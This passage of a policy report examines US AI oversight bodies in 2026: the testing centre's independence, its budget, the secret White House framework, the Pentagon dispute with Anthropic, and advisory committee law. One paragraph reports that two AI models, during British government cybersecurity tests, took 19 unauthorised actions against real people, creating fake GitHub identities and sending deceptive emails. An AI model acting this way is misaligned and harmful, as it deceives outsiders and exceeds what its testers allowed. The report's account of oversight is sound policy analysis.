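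INPO's confidentiality is harder to judge because the same secrecy that encourages candor also hides problems from the public. A shift manager will admit to a visiting engineer that his crew skips a tedious check if he knows the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO can also tell a chief executive that his plant is badly run without lawyers softening every sentence. If its reports were public, they would probably be more polite and therefore less useful.

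But secrecy protects INPO as well as the plants. GAO could use the NRC's inspection reports, emails and draft orders to reconstruct the agency's mistakes at Davis-Besse, and then press it to correct them. The public has no comparable account of what INPO's teams saw there while the lid was corroding, or what grade they gave. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether INPO gave the plant a good grade because its method had a serious flaw, or gave a bad one and failed to make the company act, and these failures would call for different remedies.

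Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. INPO could keep its interviews private and still publish each plant's grade after five years, when publication would do the company less harm. It could also let an outside investigator read the full reports after any serious failure. Plant staff might be a little more guarded, but people living near a reactor could find out whether its private grades had ever predicted trouble.

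## Are the AI bodies independent, informed and lasting?

Until 2012, Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The US testing centre for advanced AI, CAISSI, is in a rather similar position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The same small staff must look for dangers in American models and defend those models against foreign rules.

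The centre can't license a model, so a lenient test there would do less direct harm than a lenient nuclear inspection. But other officials rely on its findings and need to know whether anyone has softened them.

### Who the testers answer to

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who would not give their names. Critics worried that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of this happening.

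A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported more specifically, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before.

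Cairncross also helps run the working group on the White House accord, so he would supervise people who test models while also trying to make that voluntary agreement with the developers succeed. If the testers found that a signatory had ignored a serious fault, the finding would be useful to him as their supervisor but would embarrass him in his work on the accord.

Supporters of the move reasonably argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. David Graham's safety office at the FDA had good evidence about Vioxx but little influence over the people who could act on it. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the risk report it has commissioned.

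The centre also lacks a leader who could easily resist pressure. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now filling in. A director with a fixed term could refuse to change a finding and still keep the job.

An informal reporting line is especially hard to judge because outsiders can't see its terms. The White House could settle much of the argument by publishing them. It might keep the right to choose which models the centre tests first and to see results early, but give up any right to edit the conclusions. An inspector general could then compare a few draft reports with the final versions each year.

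Testers' job prospects could also influence their work. An official testing an OpenAI model may hope to work at OpenAI later, for several times her salary. Federal law generally stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from joining a company whose models they tested. A long ban on such moves would make recruitment even harder, since the people who understand frontier models mostly work for developers. It would be more practical to keep testers away from models made by a recent employer or a company they are discussing a job with, and to publish a yearly count of moves from government to developers and back.

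### A working group without outsiders

Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected to early reports of the administration's plans for a working group on oversight. It warned in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that a group with only government and industry members "risks formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated". The plan left out independent researchers, civil society groups, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI systems affect.

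The Super Intelligence Force is to consult consumers, among others, but consultation is weaker than membership. The people officials consult usually see only the questions officials choose to ask. A state regulator who was a member could ask, for example, why nobody had told California about an escape the group had discussed in May.

There is good reason to keep some meetings small. If Google describes a flaw it hasn't yet fixed, each extra person who hears about it could leak it. The EU deals with this by giving independent scientists a separate panel instead of seats on its Signatory Taskforce. A US group could instead reserve a few seats for outsiders with security clearances and no financial ties to developers. They would need the right to publish a dissent, with secret details removed, or they would mainly make the group look more independent than it was.

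### The Pentagon as customer, opponent and overseer

Anthropic was among the developers that won Pentagon contracts in 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have split over the dispute. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith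 Freehills Kramer.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A general has reason to want software that its maker can't alter during a war. But developers need that ability to repair a fault after release, tighten a filter or switch a model off, as Anthropic did in June after the Commerce Department's order. A military customer can therefore want a developer to give up control that a safety overseer wants it to keep.

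The Pentagon also has a large part in oversight. It includes the NSA, whose director decides which models qualify for early review, and it employs Emil Michael, who is designing the channel for reporting failures. Anthropic would be reporting its worst mistakes through a system designed by a department it is fighting in court. Even if nobody misused the reports, the company's lawyers would have good reason to keep them short.

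Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The drawback of a civilian agency is that some of the government's best hacking specialists work at the NSA. A compromise could follow the example of aviation, where NASA receives pilots' reports and passes on only what the FAA needs. A civilian agency could receive developers' reports and ask the NSA for technical help, and the law could bar anyone from using the reports in purchasing decisions or unrelated lawsuits.

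### Small budgets and many models

The Associated Press found that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The EU's AI Office is also small, with a safety team of 38.

The US centre has testing agreements with five developers. If each released a major version every two months, the centre would have 30 models to test a year. Its whole budget would come to about $330,000 per model, compared with about $2.7 million at the British institute for the same workload. The US centre must also assess Chinese models, write guidance and coordinate with other agencies.

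The comparison understates American capacity, though outsiders can't tell by how much, because the NSA and other agencies also test models. Still, developers are supposed to approach the centre first, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might ask for this because it wants competent testers, or because it prefers a friendly testing centre to a regulator. Either way, the request is welcome as long as the money doesn't come directly from OpenAI.

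More money doesn't guarantee that an overseer will stay in control of its own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It said that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building real-time monitoring. Because the institute disclosed the episode, other testers can learn from the mistake, and the public can judge the institute as well as the developers.

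### The unpublished framework

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for early access to new models was finished in August but still secret on 13 October.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House AI framework, Axios reported. On 4 August officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies that included Meta and Nvidia. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so the companies are relying largely on memory. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the discussions, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Semafor reported that some in the industry expected companies that hadn't been briefed to stay out of the scheme, because they wouldn't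 know what they were joining.

Some of the secrecy is for security reasons. Trump's June order classifies both the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for review, and a foreign government that saw them could learn which attacks American officials fear most.

But the order doesn't classify the framework itself, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The official gave no security reason, and Semafor received no answer when it asked for the reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

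Alternatively, the text may contain little worth hiding. A Semafor columnist argued that the government's methods barely exist yet. Nolan's reporting gives this some support, since a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models the framework covers. If the framework is that unfinished, outside criticism would be particularly useful.

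The critics include people who rarely agree about regulation. More than two dozen organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, asked the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street fears a "de facto licensing regime", and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators have asked how much companies influenced the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for the framework's release.

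Without the framework, outsiders can't check several basic matters:

- **Coverage.** They can't tell whether officials overlooked a model that should have had a review.
- **Timing.** The limit is 30 days, but nobody has said publicly when the clock starts or what justifies an extension.
- **Early access.** Roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models by August under unpublished criteria, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.
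- **Equal treatment.** A small developer can't find out whether officials would have let Google release the same model.

*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The public can't tell whether the review succeeded and testers found a danger, or whether the delay was arbitrary and everyone was just being cautious two weeks after the ban on Fable 5.

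De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent, since for decades the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with unclassified summaries for Congress. A company would get written reasons for a restriction and a chance to appeal to another authority.

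The yearly figures seem the easiest of these to defend. For example, reporting that officials reviewed 14 models in an average of 22 days and asked for changes to five would not help an attacker. De Mooy's proposal to let a model go ahead by default if its review isn't finished in time is riskier, because an unfinished review is no evidence of safety. She would let officials extend a restriction if they named the law that allowed it. This reduces the risk, but only if Congress has passed a suitable law.

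The testing centre has also published less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. In a letter published by his office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, arguing that open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

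Since the pause began, the centre has still assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft methods for measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The main loss seems to be reports on American models, the ones that people sceptical of the centre's independence would most want to read.

### Bodies that ended or changed

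A company that reports its near misses needs some confidence that the people receiving the reports will still be there in three years, but recent experience in the United States gives it little reason for that confidence.

| Body | Created | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | 2006 | Joint planning by officials and the companies that run power, water, banking and other essential services | The Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025 |
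| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Testing models and writing guidance | The government changed its name and mission in 2025, and its name again in 2026 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | April 2024 | Advice to Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure | The department dismissed its members in January 2025 |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Advice on the government's role, and follow-up to the accord | Its 120 days end in February 2027 |

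The AI Safety and Security Board had the kind of mixed membership that Data & Society wants. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia sat with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among developers, cloud companies, operators and governments. But the board was created under an executive order by President Biden. Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at the same time.

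The infrastructure council lasted much longer, under four presidents. It gave companies legal cover to meet officials in private and agree on joint advice. The Homeland Security secretary had created it under a power granted by Congress, and a later secretary was able to end it without asking Congress. Company lawyers then had to consider whether a routine meeting about a cyberattack might break the law on advisory committees.

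The testing centre survived, but its priorities changed. The Safety Institute's original mission had included risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security. In 2025 Lutnick said that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The new mission focused on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and added opposition to foreign regulation. The 2026 renaming mattered less, since the centre's current list of tasks is nearly identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

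Officials can fairly reply that voters elect a new president partly to change what agencies do. The centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived both renamings. Continuity matters more for some of the work than for the rest. A new administration might reasonably stop testing models for political bias, but it would have much less reason to discard records of near misses or leave companies unsure who can now read them.

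### Advisory committee law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would make a joint group more open but could make it less useful. A committee under the Act needs a written charter and a fair balance of viewpoints. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes. Its charter expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has set a different term.

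These rules would address some of the complaints about secrecy and narrow membership. But a developer won't describe an unrepaired flaw at a public meeting. Officials can close sessions that deal with classified material or trade secrets, but they have to justify each closure, and a company may not want to rely on them to close the session.

Because the Act covers only groups that give collective advice, officials can often set up a group so that the Act doesn't apply. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that people from industry who attended the task force's meetings did not count as members unless they had a vote or a veto. If the Super Intelligence Force invites six companies to every meeting but lets only officials decide, it is probably exempt. The director of national intelligence can also exempt committees that serve him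 if he finds that national security requires it. Jay Clayton, who holds that post, chairs the Force.

A group that follows the Act must have balanced membership and publish its minutes, but it may hear little about failures. A group that avoids the Act can hear more but has no obligations to the public. Congress could write an exception that keeps incident reports private but still requires a charter, some outside members and a summary of each meeting. The EU's taskforce already publishes summaries, apparently without driving companies away.

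### What a charter in law would add

Several members of Congress want to write oversight into law. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to work with them on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" and asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing. De Mooy describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. This requirement would make it harder for one administration to conceal what a company had disclosed.

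A charter could name the agency that receives reports, fix its director's term, reserve seats for outsiders and list what it must publish. This would protect the body from a new president's first-day orders, which ended the AI Safety and Security Board, but not from all political interference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a statute and commissioners with fixed terms, and Trump still dismissed one in 2025.

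The way a body is funded can also weaken it, even if it remains in law. Congress could cut the testing centre's $10 million in any year. Fees like those that support the FDA's Sentinel network last longer, but drug makers help to negotiate them. A levy on AI developers at a rate set in the statute would be steadier and give developers less to negotiate. An inspector general could check that the levy was spent on testing.

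Congress is at an impasse, so none of this is likely before the Force's term ends in February. The White House could still issue a public order naming the agency that will take over Michael's reporting channel and keep its records. A later president could revoke the order, but a developer deciding in January whether to report an escape would at least know which agency would have the report in March.
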